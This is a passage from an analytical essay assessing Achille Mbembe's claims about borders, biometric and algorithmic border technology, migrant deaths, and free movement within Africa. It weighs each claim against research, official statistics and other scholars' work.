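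A gap like this does not prove that an algorithm caused it. Applicants in Accra and Delhi may differ in savings, employment, travel history and reasons for the trip, and average income is a poor guide to the few people who apply for a visa. The Commission counts by place of application, so the figures for Ghana include foreigners living there. Some people also apply again after a refusal, which raises the refusal rate. Even if none of these differences mattered, a prejudiced official could produce the same gap without software, and so could an official faithfully applying a rule that requires a large bank balance. To isolate the effect of software, a researcher would have to compare nearly identical applicants who scored just above and just below the threshold for closer checks. That would require individual files with their scores, which no government has published.

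### Errors in face recognition

There is stronger evidence that the technology treats black people differently. In 2019 the American standards institute NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on large sets of official photographs, including some from visa applications and border crossings. Many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others. Among the application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests the training data matter.

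Britain's National Physical Laboratory found a similar pattern in software that police used to search a national database of photographs. In results the Home Office released in December 2025, searches at one setting produced a false match for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of black people. The figure was 9.9 per cent for black women and 0.4 per cent for black men. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

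The harm depends on what the software is used for. False matches at an automatic passport gate weaken security without delaying honest African travellers, but in a watchlist search they can get an innocent person detained. A gate delays travellers when it fails to match them to their own passports, and NIST found such failures more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean when it tested the lower-quality border photographs. Neither test measured what happened to the travellers afterwards, including whether an officer quickly corrected the mistake or accepted the software's result.

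### A family taken off a train

Police can also turn a body into a border without any of this equipment. In *Embodied Frictions and Frictionless Sovereignty*, Brebenel describes an incident she witnessed in May 2019 in Villach, an Austrian town about 20 kilometres from Italy. In the middle of the night, police took a woman and her two children off a train to Italy because they had no European passports. The family had tickets and valid travel documents issued by Italy, which should have allowed them to cross Austria and return. The police advised them to go to the local centre for asylum seekers, where they risked detention. When they tried to board another train many hours later, two Italian and two Austrian officers blocked them. They got back to Italy on a low-cost bus.

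Austria and Italy both belong to the Schengen area, where travellers normally cross internal borders without checks. Countries may temporarily reintroduce them, but a 2018 survey that Brebenel quotes lists Austria's checks at its borders with Hungary and Slovenia. For this family, the border appeared inside a railway carriage, much as Mbembe says it does.

Brebenel mentions no fingerprint reader, database or risk score. The officers sorted people by passport and reached the wrong conclusion. A quick electronic check of the Italian documents might have helped the family, a possibility Mbembe's account leaves little room for. The case supports the claim that sorting immobilizes people, if only for a night, but not the claim that computation is responsible. It also cannot show that Africans are the main victims. Brebenel reads the incident as racial, but she gives few details about the family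 and does not state their nationality, to avoid exploiting their experience. She is the only eyewitness cited, and her account does not include the officers' version.

### Mbembe's figures for deaths and camps

Mbembe writes on page 16 of *Africa's planetary futures* that about 34,000 people had died "over the last few years" trying to cross the Mediterranean. The number probably comes from UNITED for Intercultural Action, a European network of anti-racist groups, whose list of refugee deaths had reached 34,361 by May 2018. The list goes back to 1993 and also includes people who died in lorries, at land borders and by suicide in detention. If this was his source, Mbembe described 25 years of deaths in many places as if they had all happened in the Mediterranean within a few years.

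The International Organization for Migration, a United Nations agency, has counted deaths and disappearances in the Mediterranean since 2014. It had recorded about 18,000 by the end of 2018, roughly half of Mbembe's figure, and more than 33,000 by the end of 2025. His number was wrong for the period he described, though it is now close to the agency's count. Both lists omit boats that sank without witnesses. They also include many Syrians, Afghans and others from outside Africa, so the totals don't show how many of the dead and missing were African.

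The camp figures are harder to trace. The essay in Eurozine gives a capacity of 32,000 places in 2011 and 47,000 in 2016, a rise of 47 per cent. The most likely source is Migreurop, a network of activists and researchers that maps places where states detain migrants. Mbembe applies the figures to "these various detention facilities", but his list of camps includes Idomeni, an improvised settlement on the Greek border that people could leave, and some of the camps he means are outside the EU. A total for closed detention centres would exclude Idomeni, while counting every kind of camp would have given a figure far above 47,000 after the arrivals of 2015. Better mapping may also account for part of the increase.

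No current count uses the same definition. The closest official number is the 30,000 places that EU countries must together provide for asylum procedures at the border under the migration rules that apply from June 2026. Countries may detain people in those places but do not always have to, and the number excludes ordinary deportation centres. The requirement confirms that confinement at the border is now a planned part of European policy, but it does not show whether total capacity has risen or fallen since 2016.

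### Molnar's necrotechnics

The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar has done the fieldwork that Mbembe's essays lack, spending eight years documenting border technologies in the Arizona desert, Greek asylum centres and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. Her 2026 book, *Border Necrotechnics*, examines these technologies, including risk scoring, surveillance towers and biometric systems. Her article on the book, *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (2026), defines border necrotechnics as the assemblage of automated systems, databases and surveillance that states and companies use to decide whose lives are "killable, deportable, or indefinitely surveilled".

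The idea builds most directly on Mbembe's necropolitics, to which Molnar adds an argument about responsibility. She argues that sovereign violence once required a visible decision, but that now a database flags someone, a sensor diverts their route and an administrative platform prolongs their detention, so no single official appears to have killed anyone. Her account partly corrects Mbembe's habit of leaving out who runs the border. She names Elbit Systems, an Israeli company that markets technology for use in Arizona, and wants to end the trade-secret rules that let vendors hide their error rates.

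Her best evidence is research by the geographers Samuel Chambers, Geoffrey Boyce and a colleague, which found that deaths in the Arizona desert rose sharply after the United States introduced surveillance towers, as people shifted to more remote terrain. This links a particular technology to deaths much more closely than anything in Mbembe's work. It also complicates his claim about immobility, since the people who died had kept moving, but by a more dangerous route. But the timing alone does not show how much of the rise was due to the towers rather than to patrols, fences or hotter summers.

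Molnar's other cases are less conclusive. She attributes the death of Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan buried in the Greek border region of Evros, to cameras, drones and sensors that push people into dangerous country, but the article does not trace Mohammadi's route or explain why she took it. Molnar also describes the events at Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast, where tens of thousands of people swam around the breakwaters in late July 2026. She counts at least 88 dead, while Guillaud (2026), in *Sortir des nécrotechniques des frontières*, gives more than a hundred. These drownings in closely watched waters show that surveillance did not save people, and perhaps that fences drove them into the sea. They do not establish Molnar's conclusion that the system was "working as designed", because a government can foresee deaths and accept them without designing a system to cause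 them. The moral difference may be small, but showing that a government designed a system to kill requires different evidence from showing that it accepted deaths it foresaw.

In the Berkman Klein Center's *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies* (2026), Molnar also warns that spectacular machines such as robot dogs can obscure "less visible but equally harmful projects", such as visa-triage algorithms and biometric registration. She doubts that regulation will restrain either kind of technology. The EU's AI Act classifies border systems as high-risk, but Molnar objects that it exempts many uses in policing, national security and migration control and leaves much of the oversight to the operators.

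Governments defend the systems as protection against fraud and overstaying. In a statement reprinted in EU Reporter's *Entry/Exit System (EES) is fully operational* (2026), the Commission says that digital records help to identify overstayers, prevent irregular movements and combat identity fraud. These are legitimate aims, and a fingerprint is better than an ink stamp at exposing someone who travels under two names. The published figures do not yet show how well the system achieves these aims. The report for early 2026 contains no data on overstayers and attributes only 200 refusals to false passports, visas or residence permits.

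On 1 December 2026 the Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on a travel app. *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (Council of the EU, 2026) presents it as a gain for both travellers and border security. The app may create another of Mbembe's speed regimes, since it can shorten the queue for people with the right documents but does not help an applicant refused a visa in Dakar.

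## African mobility and the proposal to open the continent

Mbembe mainly proposes that Africans should be able to move and settle anywhere in Africa, rather than that Europe should grant them more visas. He supports this with an account of how people moved within the continent before colonial rule.

### Movement before and after colonial rule

In his 2018 Tanner lecture, Mbembe says that precolonial power worked through networks and crossroads more than through control of territory. Rulers grew strong by gathering people, including traders and refugees, and absorbing them through marriage, commerce or religion. Newcomers could belong in many ways that fell between citizen and foreigner. Borders existed, he says, but were "porous and permeable". That December he went further, telling the Portuguese newspaper Público that in the precolonial understanding of movement "borders don't exist".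 Buala published a translation of the interview as *Africa is the last frontier of capitalism*.

Scholars broadly accept the milder version. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued that land was plentiful and people were scarce across much of the continent, so rulers competed for subjects, who could leave a bad ruler. The stronger version does not hold for several large states. Asante, in what is now Ghana, posted guards on its main roads to check traders, as Ivor Wilks described in *Asante in the Nineteenth Century* (1975). In *Frontières de sable, frontières de papier* (2015), Camille Lefebvre found that states in and around present-day Niger recognized boundaries before the French arrived. Mbembe's picture of rulers welcoming strangers also leaves out the many strangers who came as captives. The Sokoto Caliphate, in today's northern Nigeria,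 probably held more than a million slaves.

Another weakness of Mbembe's philosophy of movement is that it draws on the anthropologist Marcel Griaule's disputed accounts of the cosmology of the Dogon, a people in Mali. Walter van Beek, who did his own fieldwork among the Dogon, reported in *Dogon Restudied* (1991) that he could not find the cosmology Griaule had recorded, though Griaule's defenders rejected van Beek's conclusions.

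According to the lecture, the colonial partition turned Africa into "a massive carceral space", because colonial states could tax people and exploit their labour only if they stayed put. Mbembe takes the wider explanation from Hagar Kotef's *Movement and the Ordering of Freedom* (2015). In Kotef's account, liberal thinkers value movement as a form of freedom but also fear it as a threat to order. They resolve the conflict by trusting people who seem able to restrain themselves and controlling everyone else. Kotef's examples include Israeli army checkpoints, where soldiers expect Palestinians to stop at a line that is often unmarked. Anyone who crosses it looks undisciplined, which seems to justify more control.

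Africa's colonial borders were less foreign to the continent than Mbembe suggests. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (2024), Jack Paine and colleagues studied how Europeans drew each border and found that older African political frontiers had directly influenced 62 per cent of them. Borders with local origins can still confine people, but this finding makes it harder to blame the whole idea of borders on Europe.

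### The "huge Bantustan" and the "double prison"

The Bantustans were ten territories that South Africa's apartheid government set aside for black people, divided by ethnic group, on about 13 per cent of the country's land. From 1970 the law made every black South African a citizen of one of them, including people who had never lived there. The government declared four of the territories independent and took South African citizenship away from the people it had assigned to those four. Black workers could enter white areas only on temporary terms.

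In *Africa's planetary futures* (p. 15), Mbembe writes that the "ultimate goal" of Europe's anti-immigration policies is to turn Africa into "a huge Bantustan". He gives no evidence that European governments have this goal. The comparison fits insofar as birth determines where people may live and outsiders enter mainly when someone needs their work. But apartheid South Africa stripped people of citizenship in their own country, whereas Europe mostly excludes people who never held European citizenship. This contrast is weaker for most former French colonies, whose inhabitants were French citizens from 1946 until independence.

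He also warns against a "double prison", in which Africans can neither leave the continent nor move around inside it (p. 17). The Mo Ibrahim Foundation's report *Africa on the move* (2026) supports his claim that most African migrants stay in Africa. In 2024, 54 per cent of migrants from African countries lived elsewhere on the continent, as did 72.4 per cent of those from sub-Saharan countries. About 1.8 million people from Burkina Faso lived in Côte d'Ivoire. These numbers make "prison" sound too strong, but they don't show how freely people can move, because several of the largest movements, such as those from Sudan to Chad and from South Sudan to Uganda, are largely people escaping war.

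Other evidence suggests that moving within Africa is hard and may have become harder. In Afrobarometer's *Africans support free movement, but remain divided on immigration* (2026), a survey of 50,961 people in 38 countries, 63 per cent said it was difficult to cross borders for work or trade and 23 per cent said it was easy. Marie-Laurence Flahaux and Hein de Haas found in *African migration* (2016) that migration within Africa had fallen relative to population since the 1960s, while migration to other continents had grown.

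The best evidence that Europe helps to restrict movement within Africa comes from Niger. In 2015, with European encouragement and money, its government made it a crime to transport migrants towards Libya and Algeria. Police also stopped West Africans who had a legal right to travel in Niger under a regional agreement. The military government repealed the law in November 2023. Mbembe does not discuss this case, although it supports his argument better than the comparison with Bantustans does.

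### What Mbembe proposes

The essay asks Europe to stop paying for camps and to fund the following instead (p. 17):

- harmonized identity registers across the continent
- the gradual dismantling of "thousands of internal borders"
- better roads, new transcontinental railways and highways, and river transport

Mbembe may have meant border posts and roadblocks by "thousands", which cannot refer to borders between countries. He told Público that Africa has more than fifty states with four or five borders each. Each border belongs to two states, so the total is between about 100 and 140.

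The transport proposals address a real problem. Nathalie Delapalme, the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's director, explains in allAfrica's *Trois quarts des Africains doivent obtenir un visa pour voyager* (2026) that most roads and railways were designed to carry raw materials to ports, and that a traveller between two African capitals may have to change planes in Dubai, Paris or Amsterdam. European money already goes into such projects, and *Africa on the move* counts about 55 "strategic corridors" in an EU investment programme, 12 of them priorities.

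Mbembe (2020) gives more detail about borders in his 2019 Ruth First lecture, *Blacks From Elsewhere and the Right of Abode*. He calls for a halt to deportations within Africa and a decade of preparation for phasing out colonial borders. States would first modernize the borders with electronic permits, scanners, biometric systems and joint border posts, and would waive visas or issue them on arrival. He concedes that states have the "full right" to decide whom they admit, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on deportations unless states agree to the ban.

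The right of abode is the plan's central legal element. In Ghana, it comes from section 17 of the Immigration Act of 2000. Both lectures credit it to Ghana's constitution, but the citizenship chapter, as reprinted in Ghana Immigration Service's *Legal Handbook* (2016), contains no such right. Under section 17, as quoted in a statement to Ghana's parliament published by MyJoyOnline, a minister "may" grant the status, with the president's approval, to former Ghanaians who lost their citizenship by taking another, and to people of African descent in the diaspora.

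Mbembe presents the right of abode as a fundamental right, while Ghana's version is a privilege that officials can refuse. Holders can live permanently in Ghana, enter without a visa and work without a permit. But according to the Ghana Immigration Service's *Right Of Abode*, applicants from the diaspora must provide a police report, a medical report, a non-citizen identity card and proof that they have contributed to the economy. A trader from Burkina Faso would gain nothing from Ghana's law, because it was not written for Africans from neighbouring countries.

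Mbembe says he has not found the concept of a right of abode anywhere else. But Britain's Immigration Act of 1971 used the same term, and gave the right to Commonwealth citizens with a parent born in Britain, which in practice favoured white Canadians and Australians over people from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. The 1979 free movement protocol of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, is closer to what he wants. It lets citizens of member states enter one another's countries without a visa for up to 90 days and provides for rights to live and do business there.

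### Registers, rights and networks

Mbembe's request for harmonized identity registers is in tension with his critique of biometrics, and he does not explain how the registers would avoid the same problems.

Some historians of registration defend the practice. Simon Szreter's *The Right of Registration* (2007) showed that people in England could use parish records of baptisms, marriages and burials, kept from 1538, to prove an inheritance or a claim to poor relief. He argued that this security also made it easier for workers to leave home. Keith Breckenridge, who works at the same Johannesburg institute as Mbembe, edited *Registration and Recognition* (2012) with Szreter. His chapter argues that colonial governments in Africa mostly lacked the will to register their subjects. On this view, many Africans suffer because the state keeps too few records of them.

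People without proof of birth or nationality struggle to get a passport, so a visa waiver is of little use to them. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that the births of only 51 per cent of children under five in sub-Saharan Africa had been registered, leaving about 90 million unregistered. The World Bank estimated that some 850 million people worldwide had no official proof of identity in 2021, roughly half of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

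But registers can be used to exclude people. In *Biometric State* (2014), Breckenridge traces how South African authorities used fingerprints to control black workers. Okunade (2026) recalls in *Xenophobia is becoming Africa's new nationalism* that the politics of *ivoirité*, or "Ivorianness", made long-settled migrants and their children permanent outsiders in Côte d'Ivoire. If a national register leaves such people out, harmonizing it with others would only spread the exclusion to more countries.

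A register that fits Mbembe's critique would therefore have to be narrow. It could record births, names and nationality but not ethnicity, and let people correct mistakes. Border officers could compare a traveller only with the data on the traveller's own card. The law would also have to ban the use of the records in risk profiling and let people without papers prove who they are through witnesses. Ghana already relies partly on witnesses. Applicants for the right of abode there need two Ghanaians to vouch for them, though these must be lawyers, notaries or senior officials.

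Opening the continent's borders would take time. *Africa on the move* lists the need for biometric identity documents and shared data among the reasons states hesitate to accept free movement. The registers that Mbembe wants as a step towards open borders could give states another reason to delay opening them.

Mbembe's accounts of computing are also in tension. In the 2019 essay, he describes it as a system that captures, sorts and classifies. A few months earlier, he had told Público that African ideas of movement resemble the logic of the digital world, which he said creates connections through networks "instead of tracing categories, classifying, establishing hierarchies". The two statements are compatible if he means that people can use the same technology to connect or to sort. But networks need some sorting too. The internet can deliver a message only because every connected device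 has an address, and a firewall can use that address to block traffic.

Long-distance trade in Africa also depended on knowing who people were. In *Custom and Politics in Urban Africa* (1969), the anthropologist Abner Cohen described Hausa traders in the Nigerian city of Ibadan, where landlords housed visiting merchants, vouched for them and guaranteed their debts. A stranger without such a host would have found it hard to get credit. These traders identified people through personal relationships, which a newcomer could build over time. This is perhaps the difference from digital sorting that Mbembe is looking for, although a landlord's decisions can be as unfair as those based on a database.

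### Would people return, and would they stay?

In the Tanner lecture, Mbembe predicts that people are more likely to "come and go" when borders are open. As an example, he says that Cameroonians could travel to France with only an identity card until the early 1980s and that most of them came back, but he cites no source or figures. The story is plausible, since France had relaxed entry rules for several former colonies and did not require visas from most non-European visitors until 1986.

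Research largely supports the prediction. In *The Effect of Visas on Migration Processes* (2017), Mathias Czaika and Hein de Haas compared decades of records on migration between countries and found that visa requirements reduce arrivals but also reduce departures by people from the same countries. People who struggled to get in have good reason to stay if they might not be able to return. In another 2017 study, Flahaux also found that Senegalese migrants became less likely to go home as European entry rules tightened.

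The same research also complicates Mbembe's argument. When a country drops its visa requirement, arrivals rise quickly, so more people may live there for some years even if many later leave. Open borders increase movement in both directions, and no general rule determines how many people eventually settle.

His second prediction, that "no African will want to leave" once the continent is open and well connected, is much weaker. People leave rich countries too; several million Britons live abroad. Michael Clemens found in *The Emigration Life Cycle* (2020) that emigration from poor countries tends to rise with income until average income reaches about $10,000 a year, adjusted for prices, and then to fall. As incomes rise, more people can afford the journey, and more have the education to find work abroad. Most African countries are still below that income level.

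Economists dispute this. Comparing poor countries with richer ones does not show what happens as a single country grows. Claas Schneiderheinze and David Benček, in *Higher Economic Growth in Poor Countries, Lower Migration Flows to the OECD* (2024), followed countries over time and found that growth was associated with less emigration to rich countries. If they are right, development could reduce emigration sooner than Clemens expects, but it would not end it.

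The Afrobarometer survey also gives Mbembe little support. Forty-five per cent of respondents had considered emigrating. In the 31 countries with earlier data, the share who had thought about it "a lot" rose from 18 to 25 per cent in under a decade. Only 22 per cent of potential emigrants would choose another African country, while 32 per cent would choose Europe. Serious interest was highest in West Africa, at 34 per cent, against 16 per cent in East Africa, although both regions have relatively advanced free movement agreements. Thinking about emigrating is much easier than doing it, and the two regions differ in many other ways, but regional free movement has not removed the wish to leave.

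### How far African states have gone

The African Union adopted a free movement protocol in 2018 that would introduce visa-free entry, then a right to live in another member state, and finally a right to work or run a business there. It needs 15 ratifications to take effect. According to *Africa on the move*, 32 countries have signed it but only Mali, Niger, Rwanda and São Tomé and Príncipe have ratified it, none of them since July 2022. Mali and Niger have since left ECOWAS, whose free movement rules work in practice. On 2 November 2026, Channel Africa's *African blocs call for action on AU free movement protocol* reported that regional organizations were still complaining about the low number of ratifications. Southern Africa has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, as only seven of its regional bloc's 16 members have ratified their own 2005 protocol, according to Diarra (2026) in *Only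 7 of 16 SADC States Ratify Free Movement Pact*.

Governments have done more on their own. Rwanda and Gambia admit citizens of all other African countries without a visa, and Kenya admits citizens of 51. Togo announced visa-free entry for all Africans in May 2026, and Congo-Brazzaville did the same in June, to start in early 2027, as allAfrica reports.

Visa-free access within Africa is still low overall. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation says that 28 per cent of African citizens need no visa to travel to other African countries, whereas allAfrica's *Libre circulation* (2026) describes the figure as a share of journeys. The underlying index counts pairs of countries, so it gives travel from Seychelles to Lesotho the same weight as travel from Nigeria to Ghana. By that measure, visa-free access has grown by only eight percentage points in ten years.

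Digital permits have not necessarily made borders more open. Thirty-one African countries now offer electronic visas. Some have replaced visas with electronic travel authorizations, which AfDB and African Union Commission (2024) warn "resemble features of a visa". Mbembe recommended electronic permits in 2019 as a step towards removing borders, but a state can just as easily use them to keep its border and run it more efficiently.

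Public hostility is another obstacle, most visibly in South Africa. Anti-immigration groups told undocumented foreigners to leave by 30 June 2026. About 25,000 foreigners had left by then, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thousands protest in South Africa against immigration* (2026). allAfrica's *South Africa Protesters Confront Migrant Homes During Nationwide Marches* (2026) describes marchers stopping outside buildings where they believed undocumented migrants lived and telling the residents to leave.

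Migration then dominated the campaign for the local elections of 4 November, although local councils do not control it. The party ActionSA put "South Africans first" at the centre of its manifesto, according to allAfrica's *ActionSA Takes the Anti-Foreigner Slogan to the Ballot Box* (2026). Its founder, Herman Mashaba, was the Johannesburg mayor whom Mbembe had attacked in his 2019 lecture.

Mbembe explains South African hostility as a racism that black nationalists took over from apartheid and turned against other Africans. That may explain some of the methods used, such as police stops based on appearance, but not why similar campaigns occur elsewhere. Okunade points out that Ghana forced out between 140,000 and 200,000 migrants in 1969, many of them Nigerians, and that Nigeria expelled more than a million people in 1983, many of them Ghanaians. Neither country had apartheid. Okunade argues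 that in Nigeria, as in South Africa, economic trouble made migrants a convenient target.

Public opinion partly supports Mbembe's proposal. In the Afrobarometer survey, 56 per cent said people should be able to move freely across borders in their region. But 64 per cent wanted their own country to admit fewer foreign job seekers or none, and 70 per cent said the same about refugees. Many people evidently want to enter neighbouring countries freely without giving their neighbours the same freedom. Resistance was strongest among the most educated, skilled and wealthy, the groups that supply most of the ministers and officials who would have to open the borders.
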